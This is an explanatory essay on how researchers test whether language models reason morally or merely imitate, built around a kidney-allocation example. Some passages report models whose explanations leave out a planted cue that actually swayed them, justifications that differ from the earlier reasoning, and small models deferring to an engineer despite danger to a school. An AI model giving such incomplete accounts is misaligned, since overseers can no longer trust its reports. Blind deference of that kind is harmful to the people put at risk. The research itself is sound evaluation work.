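A model that can list the right considerations may still base its judgement on something else. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting an unrelated story or picture before each case. They chose 30 short stories and 30 pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out anything as serious as a death in the family, since that could excuse a person from ordinary duties.

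All the story experiments used Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and the much more capable GPT-4.1. The cases included 687 with a clear right answer, such as whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim, and 680 in which every option broke some moral rule. The experiments measured how the story changed the probability of each answer.

On the hard cases, the average size of the change was between 10 and 21 percentage points, depending on the model, so even GPT-4.1 shifted by at least 10 points on average. These averages ignore direction. If a story raises the chance of an action from 40% to 60% in one case and lowers it from 60% to 40% in another, the average size is 20 points, although the net change is zero. On the clear cases, where direction is easier to interpret, unpleasant stories reduced Llama's probability of choosing the right action by about 30 points.

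Unpleasant stories lowered Llama's probability of choosing the right action by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones, so most of its 30-point fall came from having any unrelated text in front of the case. By contrast, on 500 situations from the Norm Bank, the collection behind Delphi, unpleasant stories raised Gemma's probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 compared with a neutral one. Both models fail the invariance half of robustness, but a developer would have to fix them in different ways.

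Two of these models also appear in Zhu and Lazar's study. Llama 3.2 3B listed 81% of the philosophers' points, and Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 on the rewritten guides. The comparison is rough because the cases and answer formats differed, but a model whose verdicts can swing this far after a story about a bad smell is not a good moral reasoner. The scores from the guides do not show this problem, which is the strongest reason to think such scores measure something other than judgement.

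The finding is less informative about the best models. Three of the four models in the story experiments are small, with only three or four billion parameters. In most of the tests, the models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. A model that works through the case might notice that the story is irrelevant and ignore it. On 250 longer quarrels from Reddit, the models did write out brief reasoning, and the stories still changed the probability of some verdicts by up to 28 percentage points, but in no consistent direction. Pictures had weaker effects than stories.

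People may have the same weakness. Shaw and colleagues took their idea from experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though critics dispute how much such experiments show. If the effect is real, a human committee is also an imperfect standard, because irrelevant circumstances can affect its judgement.

Wording can matter as much as added text. Kilov and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman reversed models' ethical verdicts by rephrasing the cases without changing their moral content. The same models had done better than people on a standard ethics dataset. Those models are now very old, so their errors are weak evidence about current models. But the dataset's limitation remains, because a model's score on one wording of each case doesn't show how it would judge another wording.

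### Do the reasons match the choices?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues looked for models whose written reasons don't fit their choices. They gave six well-known dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and several versions of Qwen3. Then they had an LLM classify the responses by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. In the early stages people reason about punishment and self-interest, in the middle stages about social expectations and rules, and in the last two about abstract principles.

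The classifier put 86% of the models' responses in the last two stages of moral reasoning, where the study places about 20% of people. In most models, the stage of the reasoning was associated with the stage of the chosen action, at 0.61 on a correlation-like measure where 1 is a perfect association. Some models justified their choices with reasoning from a higher stage than the choices themselves fitted. This gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, both of which had extra training in reasoning.

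The researchers suggest that training has taught models to use the language of mature moral thought without the thinking behind it, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Their evidence for a mismatch between models' reasons and actions is weaker than it seems, because an action doesn't indicate a stage of moral development the way a reason does. In one of the dilemmas, a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife's life. He might refuse because he fears prison or because he thinks property rights hold for everyone. His refusal alone can't show which stage he has reached, so a model that refuses on principle hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

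The researchers also fault the models for scoring at nearly the same stage in every dilemma. But the stage shows only the kind of reason a model gave. A model could argue from urgency in one case and from fair queueing in another, and the classifier might put both at stage 5. To show that the model was ignoring the details, the researchers would have had to change them and see whether its verdict changed.

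A more direct approach is to change a model's reasoning and see whether its choice changes. MoReBench replaced models' own thinking with some of the expert analyses from the 30 cases described above, then let the models finish. gpt-oss-120b changed its choice 81% of the time when the expert argued for the option it had not chosen, and 2% of the time when the expert argued for the one it had. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were 92% and about 10%.

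The written reasoning clearly affected the choice, a more encouraging result than *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* might suggest. *MoReBench* concludes that the traces are probably faithful, which goes a little too far. The experiment shows what happens when someone replaces the reasoning, but not where the model's own reasoning comes from. An AI that leans towards whichever kidney patient's file comes first might write an argument for that patient and then follow it. Replacing the argument would change the recommendation, even though the order of the files had determined the original one.

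In the same experiment, the experts' texts for the two sides earned nearly equal scores, but the models usually went along with whichever one they received. They saw only one side at a time and had no sign that the words weren't their own, so this differs from giving in to an insistent surgeon. The result suggests that a model that happens to start reasoning in favor of one patient may well end up favoring that patient, so the committee would be wise to run the same case several times.

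### How well the findings apply to newer models

The newest models in these studies came out in the first half of 2026, and developers have since released considerably more capable ones.

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 |
| *MoReBench* | GPT-5 (three sizes), Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 (three versions), gpt-oss (two), DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, Qwen3 (two) |
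| *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, Qwen3 (four), Llama 4 Scout and 3.3, Ministral 8B |
| Shaw and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 (3B for stories, 11B for pictures), Qwen3 4B and its vision version |
| Zhu and Lazar | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and R1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2 Pro, Qwen 3.5 397B, and six small models |

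The result about buried details is the most likely to be out of date. It comes from the oldest set of models, the differences were modest, and three of the six models already did as well as the public. Newer models are much better at finding things in long documents, which ought to help with a note in a patient's file but may not be enough, because finding a note on request is easier than realising, unprompted, that it matters. The stories in the experiment were also far shorter than a medical record, so a hospital could not use even the original result to estimate how often a model would miss something in several hundred pages.

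General progress is a poor guide to how these scores have changed. Across the 14 models in MoReBench, the scores for thinking traces had almost no correlation with results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, or with how much users liked the model. In several families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest. MoReBench suggests this may be partly because smaller models write out more of their reasoning, so the lack of correlation may be another effect of length. Either way, a large improvement in mathematics doesn't show whether a model has improved as much at weighing two patients' claims.

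The survey's percentages have probably shifted as well. Snoswell and colleagues finished their search in July 2025 and found that the number of studies had been doubling about every 14 months. If that rate has continued, the literature has more than doubled since then. Some of the newer work, including MoReBench, does not grade verdicts against an answer key.

Running the old tests on new models would help, but the results could be misleading because the models may have trained on the test cases. Kilov and colleagues have published their cases, and half of MoReBench is public. The MoReBench team kept the other 500 cases private to keep models from training on them.

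## How could a test tell moral reasoning from imitation?

Keeping test cases private stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still recognise the type of case and produce the kind of answer people usually give. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, proposes tests that would be harder to pass in this way. It was written by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight co-authors, including Joshua May and several researchers at Google DeepMind.

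### Three obstacles

Haas and colleagues begin with the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any, and the outputs may look the same. An LLM's training data usually includes the standard test questions and what experts wrote about them. Psychologists also designed many of those questions to expose human biases, and an LLM has different weaknesses. As UAB Reporter explains, a small change in the form of a question can completely alter a model's answer. In one case the roadmap cites, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to write a short reply or choose from a list.

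Moral cases also have many moral and non-moral dimensions, whose relevance depends on context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A model has to tell relevant details from irrelevant ones, so Haas and colleagues want testers to vary many details of both kinds in each question.

The remaining obstacle is pluralism. Norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, and the same few models serve people all over the world. May and his co-authors don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest it may take a global initiative to develop tests for particular cultures. Pluralism also makes imitation harder to detect. If an AI favours the older kidney patient in one country and the younger in another, it may be copying local opinion, or it may be taking into account that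 patients in the second country wait much longer for another kidney. Testers could find out which by changing the waiting time while keeping the country the same.

The roadmap recommends both adversarial tests, designed to make an imitator fail, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive signs of competence. May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

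### Cases without a familiar answer

According to UAB Reporter, one of the roadmap's adversarial examples involves artificial insemination and "a father becoming his own half-brother". Nobody can be his own half-brother, but an infertile man can be half-brother to the child he is raising if his own father donated the sperm.

Moore and Gottlieb's lecture *Moral evaluations*, which covers the facsimile problem, compares two versions of such a case. In one, the husband doesn't know he is infertile. His father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents.

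Most of what people have written about a man fathering a child with his son's wife condemns it. An imitator that relied on the resemblance might condemn both versions, whereas someone who considered why the first is wrong would notice that the second involves no deception or betrayal. But a model could also judge both correctly for a crude reason, such as approving of anything that happens in a licensed clinic. The two versions differ in the method, the husband's consent and the secrecy, so testers also need versions that change only some of these. For example, if the father donates through the clinic and nobody tells the husband, there is still deception but no sex.

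An imitator could pass only by combining what it had learned about deception, consent and fertility treatment in a way that nobody had written down, which is already a good part of reasoning about the case. But it is difficult to keep cases unfamiliar. *Nature* has now published this one, so future models will probably have been trained on it.

A model can also fail such a test even though it can reason morally. RIET Lab built a small benchmark on applying moral principles, and twelve leading models scored poorly. Follow-up experiments suggested that much of the problem came from the required output format and the task instructions. Testers should therefore present each case in several formats before concluding that a model cannot reason about it.

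### A variation test for the kidney committee

Suppose the hospital wants to test an AI before letting it recommend patients. Transplant staff write 50 pairs of complete patient files and keep them unpublished. A panel that includes ethicists and former patients decides in advance which changes to the files should affect the AI's recommendation, and in which direction. Staff then make ten variations of each pair with irrelevant changes, and a separate set with relevant changes.

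| Change to the files | Expected effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|
| The older patient's file comes second | None |
| The younger patient's name suggests a different ethnic group | None |
| The files include an "urgent" complaint about parking | None |
| The AI must choose from a list instead of writing a reply | None |
| The older patient's daughter is a compatible donor | Towards the younger patient |
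| Antibodies make another match for the younger patient unlikely | Towards the younger patient |
| The younger patient's sister will donate a kidney next month | Towards the older patient |
| The younger patient has three children | Disputed, so record it without marking it |

The parking complaint uses the word "urgent" about something that isn't urgent. Staff could also test the reverse by describing a dying patient only through his test results, without the word "urgent". A system that had only learned which words accompany which verdicts would tend to get both cases wrong.

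An imitator that was good at predicting what thoughtful surgeons say could still pass everything in the table. Staff could make this harder by adding a relevant fact that no surgeon has ever had to consider. For example, they could write in the file that a new machine can preserve the donor kidney for a month instead of a day or two. The committee could then wait for the result of the daughter's test, and the AI should say so. An AI that copied the pattern of past cases would still name a patient tonight.

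#### What 500 unchanged verdicts show

Suppose none of the 500 irrelevant variations changes the AI's verdict. The AI may still be unstable, because a rare fault can fail to appear in 500 trials. Let p be the chance of a change in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no change in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

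(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 500 independent trials, the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%.

But the ten variations of one pair share nearly all their facts. If one patient's claim is overwhelming, the AI may give the same verdict in all ten, and the last nine trials add almost no evidence to the first. In the extreme case, only the 50 pairs count as independent, and the bound is 3/50, or 6%. For a hospital with 300 such decisions a year, up to about 18 recommendations could then depend on something irrelevant, rather than about 2.

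The truth will usually lie somewhere between the two. If ρ is the correlation between trials on the same pair, and each pair has m variations, the trials are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 500 trials, ten variations and a correlation of 0.2, this gives about 179 independent trials and an upper bound of 1.7%. If no verdict changed, however, the results can't be used to estimate ρ, and the hospital should use the more cautious bound of 6%, which counts each pair as one trial. More variations of the same 50 pairs would not lower that figure. To reach 0.6% this way, staff would have to write 500 different pairs, and even then the bound would apply only to cases and variations like the ones they wrote.

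Repeating a prompt doesn't solve the problem either. In simulations by Libert and colleagues, 100 runs of one wording estimated how often an agent chose an action with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Rewording the same situation without changing any relevant fact moved that rate by as much as 99 points. So the 100 runs precisely measured the agent's response to one wording, but poorly measured its response to the situation.

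Current models would probably not get through 500 trials without changing a verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) tested models on 2,939 quarrels from Reddit and found that small edits to the text reversed 7.5% of verdicts. Most of that was ordinary randomness, since verdicts changed 4–13% of the time when models were given the same text again. Retelling the quarrel from another point of view reversed 24.3%. The hospital would therefore have to run each unaltered file several times to learn how often the verdict changes by itself. It would also have to decide whether point of view is irrelevant, since a reader has some reason to trust a neutral account more than one from a party to the quarrel.

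#### Automating the comparison

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) automated a test of this kind in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Language models generated 1,000 short cases covering five types of moral concern in four areas of life. The researchers then placed unrelated stories or old chat logs before the cases, or had GPT-5.4 add irrelevant details to them. Two experts checked a sample of 30 altered cases and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the added text.

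The researchers needed a way to compare the lists without a human or an LLM as judge. They converted each feature into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely two such lists point in the same direction. If a₁ to aₙ are the features from the clean case and the bⱼ are those from the noisy case, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

The measure scores each feature by its similarity to the closest match in the other list, then averages these scores. Answers to unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Answers to the clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, although the noise often changed how many features a model listed. A much smaller model's answers to the two versions scored close to the level for unrelated cases, which suggests the measure can detect instability.

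Kilov and colleagues point out that an imitator could pass by giving the same template every time. "Consider everyone's wellbeing, fairness and honesty" would be perfectly stable without responding to any detail of the case. Averaging the match scores can also hide a lost feature. Suppose a model finds ten features in the clean kidney file and loses the daughter's offer in the noisy one. If the other nine match at 0.90 and the lost one at 0.60, the score is 0.87, which is higher than the average score of any of the eight models. The method also compares lists of features, not verdicts, so its results are compatible with the earlier finding by Shaw and colleagues that irrelevant stories shift models' verdicts.

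### If everyone approved

Another test directly addresses the possibility that a model is only predicting approval. In the moral-conventional task, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel and others developed for children, an experimenter describes a forbidden act and asks whether it would still be wrong if the rules allowed it. Even young children usually say that hitting another child would still be wrong, but that talking without raising your hand would be fine.

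The committee's AI could be asked similar questions. Would it be wrong to give kidneys to the highest bidder if everyone in the country approved? Would it be wrong to list the files by date of birth if the hospital switched to that order? An AI that treats approval as its standard should answer no to both.

Testers should word the question carefully, because approval by the people affected can change what is right. If the younger patient willingly gives up her place, passing her over no longer wrongs her in the same way. The testers should therefore specify that the public approves but the patient who loses the kidney does not. Some rules are also partly conventional. A hospital can reasonably count waiting time from the start of dialysis or from the day a patient joined the list, but switching between the two may be unfair to patients who relied on the old rule. A relativist who believes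 that morality consists of a society's agreements would also answer differently from most people without reasoning badly.

To pass the standard version, an imitator only has to learn to answer "still wrong" for acts like hitting and stealing and "fine" for acts involving clothes and manners. Psychologists have published such items for decades, and they have had the same problem when testing people. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, who later led the modified moral Turing test, and two colleagues told prisoners in advance that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule. Prisoners who scored high on psychopathy sorted the acts about as well as the others did, so they evidently knew what society counts as a moral wrong, whatever they felt about it.

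Invented customs would make the task harder for an imitator. Suppose that in some society people show contempt for the dead by leaving a chair empty. Leaving one empty at a funeral there hurts the family but would be harmless if the custom changed, whereas hitting a relative would hurt under any custom. An imitator would have to work out how each act causes harm, because the acts that depend on custom no longer sound like questions of etiquette.

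### Making the model defend itself

Testers can also let a model choose any verdict and then attack its argument. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, did this with nine models and 200 dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer. The procedure has four steps:

- The model gives a verdict in its own words, with its reasoning and its justification.
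- Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the type of argument, usually from a list of 13 types based on the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton, and adapts the standard objections to that type of argument to the case.
- The model answers the objections.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mark the defence. They assess whether its claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether together they give enough support for it.

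If the kidney AI argued that the committee should put saving a life first, a standard objection would be that the life might be saved another way. An AI that had read the file properly would bring up the daughter at this point.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on any criterion, and people resolved the disagreements. About 18% of the marked defences failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 produced two-thirds of the failures. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words such as "might" and "could". Only 2.1% contradicted or abandoned the original argument.

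Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, for these dilemmas, the results disprove the strongest form of the facsimile hypothesis, on which an imitator collapses as soon as someone challenges the steps of its argument. The models did not collapse, but perhaps imitators don't either. LLMs have read an enormous number of debates, and the objections came from a standard list. To pass, an imitator would have to produce relevant replies to familiar kinds of objection, which LLMs do well on almost any subject.

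As a control, testers could start a new session after the AI has recommended the older patient and tell it to defend choosing the younger one. If it defended both choices equally well, its score would measure its skill at arguing and would be little evidence of whether it had a reason for its own choice.

The scoring can also penalize models that respond well to criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% of the time, mostly because its answers did not fully support the original conclusion after questioning. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot separate a justified concession from evasion. If a surgeon mentions the younger patient's antibodies, the AI should concede that its case for the older man is weaker. Testers could present equal numbers of sound and empty objections and score whether the AI concedes only to the sound ones. An imitator that had learned either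 to always stand firm or to always concede would then fail half the time.

### Consistency without an answer key

The same three researchers tested the same nine models for consistency, using the simulations of AI agents described by Libert and colleagues. In each simulation the agent either takes a certain action or doesn't, and both choices are defensible. The researchers measured how often it acted across five wordings and five levels of severity, with 100 runs of each combination. They then scored four properties, each of which is 1 at best:

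- **Stability** falls as the rate of acting varies more between wordings of the same situation.
- **Monotonicity** is the overall change in that rate from the lowest level of severity to the highest, divided by the total movement along the way.
- **Decisiveness** is the average of 1 − 4p(1 − p) over the five levels, where p is the rate of acting. It is 0 when the agent acts half the time.
- **Pareto viability** is 2c − 1, where c is how often the agent makes the right choice once everyone affected and everyone in authority agrees on it.

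The stability and monotonicity scores allow for random variation between runs. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of all four scores, counting a negative Pareto score as 0, so a model that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

In the kidney example, testers could shorten the older patient's life expectancy without a transplant in steps, from a year to a week. Suppose the AI recommends giving him the kidney in 20%, 40%, 30%, 70% and 90% of runs. The rate rises by 70 points overall, but the individual changes add up to 20 + 10 + 40 + 20 = 90 points, so its monotonicity is 70/90, or 0.78, before any correction for chance. The drop from 40% to 30% is suspicious, because having less time to live should not weaken his claim. The decisiveness score is harder to justify here, because an even split between two equally strong claims would score 0.

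None of the nine models averaged more than 0.75 across the three simulations. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, 0.53, but the highest score for defending its verdicts, 0.89. It was also one of the two judges of those defences, and the judges had only its public justifications to mark. Defending a verdict well and reaching the same verdict twice seem to be separate abilities, so a hospital would need to test for both.

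An imitator could pass this test with a single rule, such as "recommend the older patient unless everyone agrees on the younger". This rule gets full marks on all four properties, even though it ignores how ill anyone is. Something close to this happened in the simulation of a chemical spill, where Llama 3.3 scored 1.00. Several of the smaller models always deferred to the engineer on site, whether the leak was contained or about to poison a school. Libert and colleagues recognise that training models to score well on their measures might make the models rigid, and recommend using the scores as a check, not a training goal. Combining the scores with the relevant changes in the kidney test would catch the single rule, because its recommendation doesn't change when the daughter turns out to be a match.

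### Evidence from inside the model

All these tests infer the process from the output. Testers can examine the process more directly by planting a cue that shouldn't matter and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. For example, they might add a note saying that the chair prefers the younger patient. If the AI then switches to her and explains the choice entirely by the years she would gain, its explanation has left out a cause. Henselmans and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which models justified their answers without mentioning a bias that the researchers had introduced. Those models are old, but the method works on any model. To pass, an imitator would have to ignore the cue or disclose its influence. Disclosing it would make the explanation more honest, but the cue would still not be a good reason for the choice.

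Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may reveal more than the justification it gives afterwards. In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, models used different types of argument in the two texts in 20–42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications (16%) as in the earlier reasoning (8%). A committee that read only the justifications might overestimate how much the AI considered outcomes while deciding. The models also defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their justifications, perhaps partly because they could see both texts.

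Outsiders often can't make this comparison. GPT-5.4 returns its reasoning in encrypted form, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro return only a summary, which may not match the original. A hospital would need the developer's cooperation to make the comparison.

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model while it works. They might train a simple program to tell from those numbers whether the older patient is close to death. If the program succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, they can run the model on two files that differ only in his life expectancy, copy some of the numbers from one run into the other, and see whether the recommendation changes. According to Henselmans and colleagues, researchers can trace causal links like this in smaller models, but not yet well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally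 relevant considerations.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are more hopeful. They argue that if we can determine when an AI isn't acting from a given reason, we can presumably determine when it is. But showing that an AI did act from its stated reason is harder, because it requires ruling out the alternatives, whereas a single planted cue can show that the stated reason doesn't fully explain its judgement.

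It is especially hard to rule out that a model is only predicting what hospital committees would decide. Such a model must also keep track of urgency, because committees care about it, so finding that urgency affects the recommendation would not distinguish a predictor from a reasoner. Testers would have to find out whether urgency affects the verdict directly or only through an estimate of what people would say, for instance by changing that estimate inside the model while leaving urgency alone. Although this test is the furthest from being practical, it is the most promising in principle because an imitator could not pass it by choosing better words.

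### A model that has read nothing recent

Most of these designs have to work around the possibility that the answer is in the model's training data. A developer could instead train a model only on text from before a moral change and ask it for the arguments in favour of the change. The result would also be evidence on whether a system that learns from past judgements can improve on them.

Suitable models have begun to appear. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares its own model with others whose training text ends in 1875, 1899, 1900 and 1930. The largest is Talkie, which *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes as a "vintage" language model. It has 13 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page also offers a modern twin with the same design and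 amount of training computation. If the twin passed a test and Talkie failed it, the difference would have to come from their training text.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such a model can find the arguments for a later moral change. The closest work is *ProgressGym* (2024), which further trained Llama 3 on historical texts to produce models for each century from the 13th to the 21st. Llama 3 had already been trained on a great deal of modern writing, so any modern argument these models produced might have come from that earlier training.

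Testers could describe to Talkie the rule that a woman must leave her job when she marries, which many schools and offices still enforced in 1930, and ask what, if anything, is wrong with it. Campaigners had attacked such rules by then, so Talkie's training data may include their arguments. The developer would first have to remove those texts, along with misdated books and modern editors' introductions. Testers should not use Talkie's chat version, because another language model judged its answers during training and may have passed on present-day values.

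The test also needs proposals that turned out badly, such as compulsory sterilisation of the "unfit", which many educated people in 1930 regarded as progress. A model that argued fluently for every reform would show only that it can argue. Testers could make ten pairs, each with one reform that people now accept and one that they now reject, and ask the model which has the better case. A model that guessed would choose the accepted reform in at least nine pairs only about 1% of the time. But scoring the answers this way assumes that present opinion is right about all twenty reforms, so the testers should choose reforms on which the arguments, and not just opinion, are very one-sided.

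A failure would be hard to interpret because Talkie is small and weak by current standards. Testers could first check whether its modern twin reasons competently about cases that are new to both.

The kidney case would suit Talkie. Surgeons first transplanted a human kidney into a patient in 1933, so Talkie's training data can't include any debate about who should get one. Testers could explain dialysis and transplants in a few paragraphs and describe the two patients. The training data presumably does include discussions of lifeboats, famines and battlefield surgeons. Talkie would have no verdicts on kidneys to copy, so to say anything useful it would have to identify which reasons from those older cases apply to this one. Doing so comes close to what Hills requires for moral understanding.

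## Could any empirical test show that the threshold has been met?

Suppose Talkie applied the right reasons from the lifeboat and famine cases to the two kidney patients, and a more capable model then passed every other test the hospital could devise. The hospital would still have to decide whether that model had reached the threshold, the level of capacity at which the hospital may give an AI a stated role in moral deliberation. Critics give four main reasons to doubt that a test could settle this. Moral questions have no agreed answers to test against, a model can reach good answers through the wrong kind of process, success on some cases may not carry over to others, and someone has to choose where the threshold lies. Better tests can do much to address the lack of agreed answers, but they can't determine where the threshold should lie.

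### Testing without an answer key

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark combines a dataset with a way of scoring performance, and scoring requires ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct. Anyone who publishes a benchmark of moral verdicts therefore assumes that there are correct moral answers and that people can know them. They object that researchers take this disputed philosophical theory for granted, though they don't deny that there are moral facts.

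Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A developer could score a car's software by how closely it matched the players' choices, but the score would only measure agreement with those players, just as Delphi's measured agreement with crowdworkers. Using philosophers' dilemmas as test questions causes a different problem, which *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) also discusses. Philosophers write dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories or intuitions, so a dilemma with an obvious correct answer would be useless to them. Philippa Foot, for instance, introduced the runaway trolley to help people think about abortion.

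What an AI would have to do to pass depends on what moral judgements are, which is a question in metaethics.

| View | What a moral judgement is | What passing would require |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A claim about moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks | Getting those facts right, for the reasons that make them so |
| Constructivism | A claim about what people would conclude under suitable conditions, such as fair and informed discussion | Reaching verdicts that would survive that procedure |
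| Expressivism | The expression of an attitude, such as disapproval, and not a description of anything | Having a coherent, well-informed set of attitudes, or something that works like one |

A realist may think there is a fact about who should get the kidney, but the hospital has no independent way to find it out, so it has no answer key for testing the AI. A constructivist would examine the procedure, perhaps by asking whether both patients could accept the AI's rule if neither knew which of them was older. Constructivists disagree about the right procedure, though, so an AI might pass one constructivist's test and fail another's. For an expressivist, a tester who marks an answer wrong is also expressing an attitude. On this view, an AI with no attitudes, or anything like them, could predict moral judgements but couldn't make any.

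LaCroix and Luccioni conclude too quickly that moral benchmarks are impossible if realism is false. Constructivists have a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on independent moral facts, and expressivists can also tell good moral reasoning from bad. Lu (2026) points out in *Meta-ethics and AI* that some expressivists describe a logic of attitudes, while others allow moral claims to be true in a minimal sense. An expressivist could therefore fault an AI that condemns favouring the rich and then favours a rich patient. LaCroix and Luccioni's argument is much stronger if error theory is correct. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false, because such claims presuppose objective values that don't exist. They could accept a test of whether an AI's advice helps people cooperate, but not a test of whether the advice is morally right.

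Snoswell and colleagues propose assessing whether an AI's answers are reasonable and consistent, instead of comparing them with ground truth. Testers can mark an answer as unreasonable without deciding which answer is correct. An AI that invents a patient's waiting time, or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, has answered badly regardless of which patient should get the kidney. Realists, constructivists and expressivists can agree on that. Testing for consistency requires even less agreement. If an AI ranks patient A above B and B above C, it should presumably rank A above C (transitivity). *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses transitivity as a test of moral competence.

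Testers could also check whether the AI's verdict follows from a particular moral theory, without assuming that the theory is true. Kierans and colleagues point out that researchers have no shared dataset of what each theory requires. A model may therefore do well on one team's version of consequentialism and badly on another's, and testers couldn't tell which result to believe.

Marking unreasonable answers can rule out some systems, but it is less useful for identifying good ones. When both kidney patients have strong claims, both verdicts are reasonable, so an AI that chooses at random will pass unless the testers also mark its reasons. Someone must also decide which answers are unreasonable, and that person may share the prejudices of the time. Testers can reduce this risk by failing only answers that people of very different outlooks reject, but that makes the test easier. *The Pluralistic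 Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' judgements of real dilemmas matched people's where most people agreed. Where people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. A test of clear cases would therefore mostly cover what models already do well.

### Good answers from the wrong process

An AI might give only reasonable answers without doing any reasoning. Ned Block described a machine that does this in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. In his thought experiment, a team writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's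 next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

If the team did its work well, the machine's recommendation would take account of the daughter's offer of a kidney and wouldn't depend on the order of the files, and the machine would produce a defence against every objection. It would pass any typed test of up to an hour. Yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant moves aren't evidence of his own skill at chess.

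One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses a figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, so a conversation of 100 such sentences could go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. His reply succeeds as an argument against the definition, but a hospital wants to know what passing the test is evidence of, and a machine that nobody could build is a poor reason to doubt that evidence.

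Some philosophers also reject Block's conclusion. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines that scientists have a working computer model of a mind and automatically convert it into an enormous table that gives the same replies, so nobody has to compose them in advance. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we granted the original program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

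An LLM isn't a lookup table of this kind, since nobody has written down its reply to a new patient's file. Block also gives an example closer to the worry about imitation, in which a computer calculates the movement of every particle in a philosopher's body. The computer could produce everything the philosopher would say, but Block thinks it would be simulating philosophy without doing any. An AI that only predicted what a thoughtful surgeon would say might be simulating moral reasoning in the same sense. The surgeon case is less clear than the lookup table, because a system that predicts the surgeon well in unfamiliar cases may have to work through the surgeon's reasons in some form.

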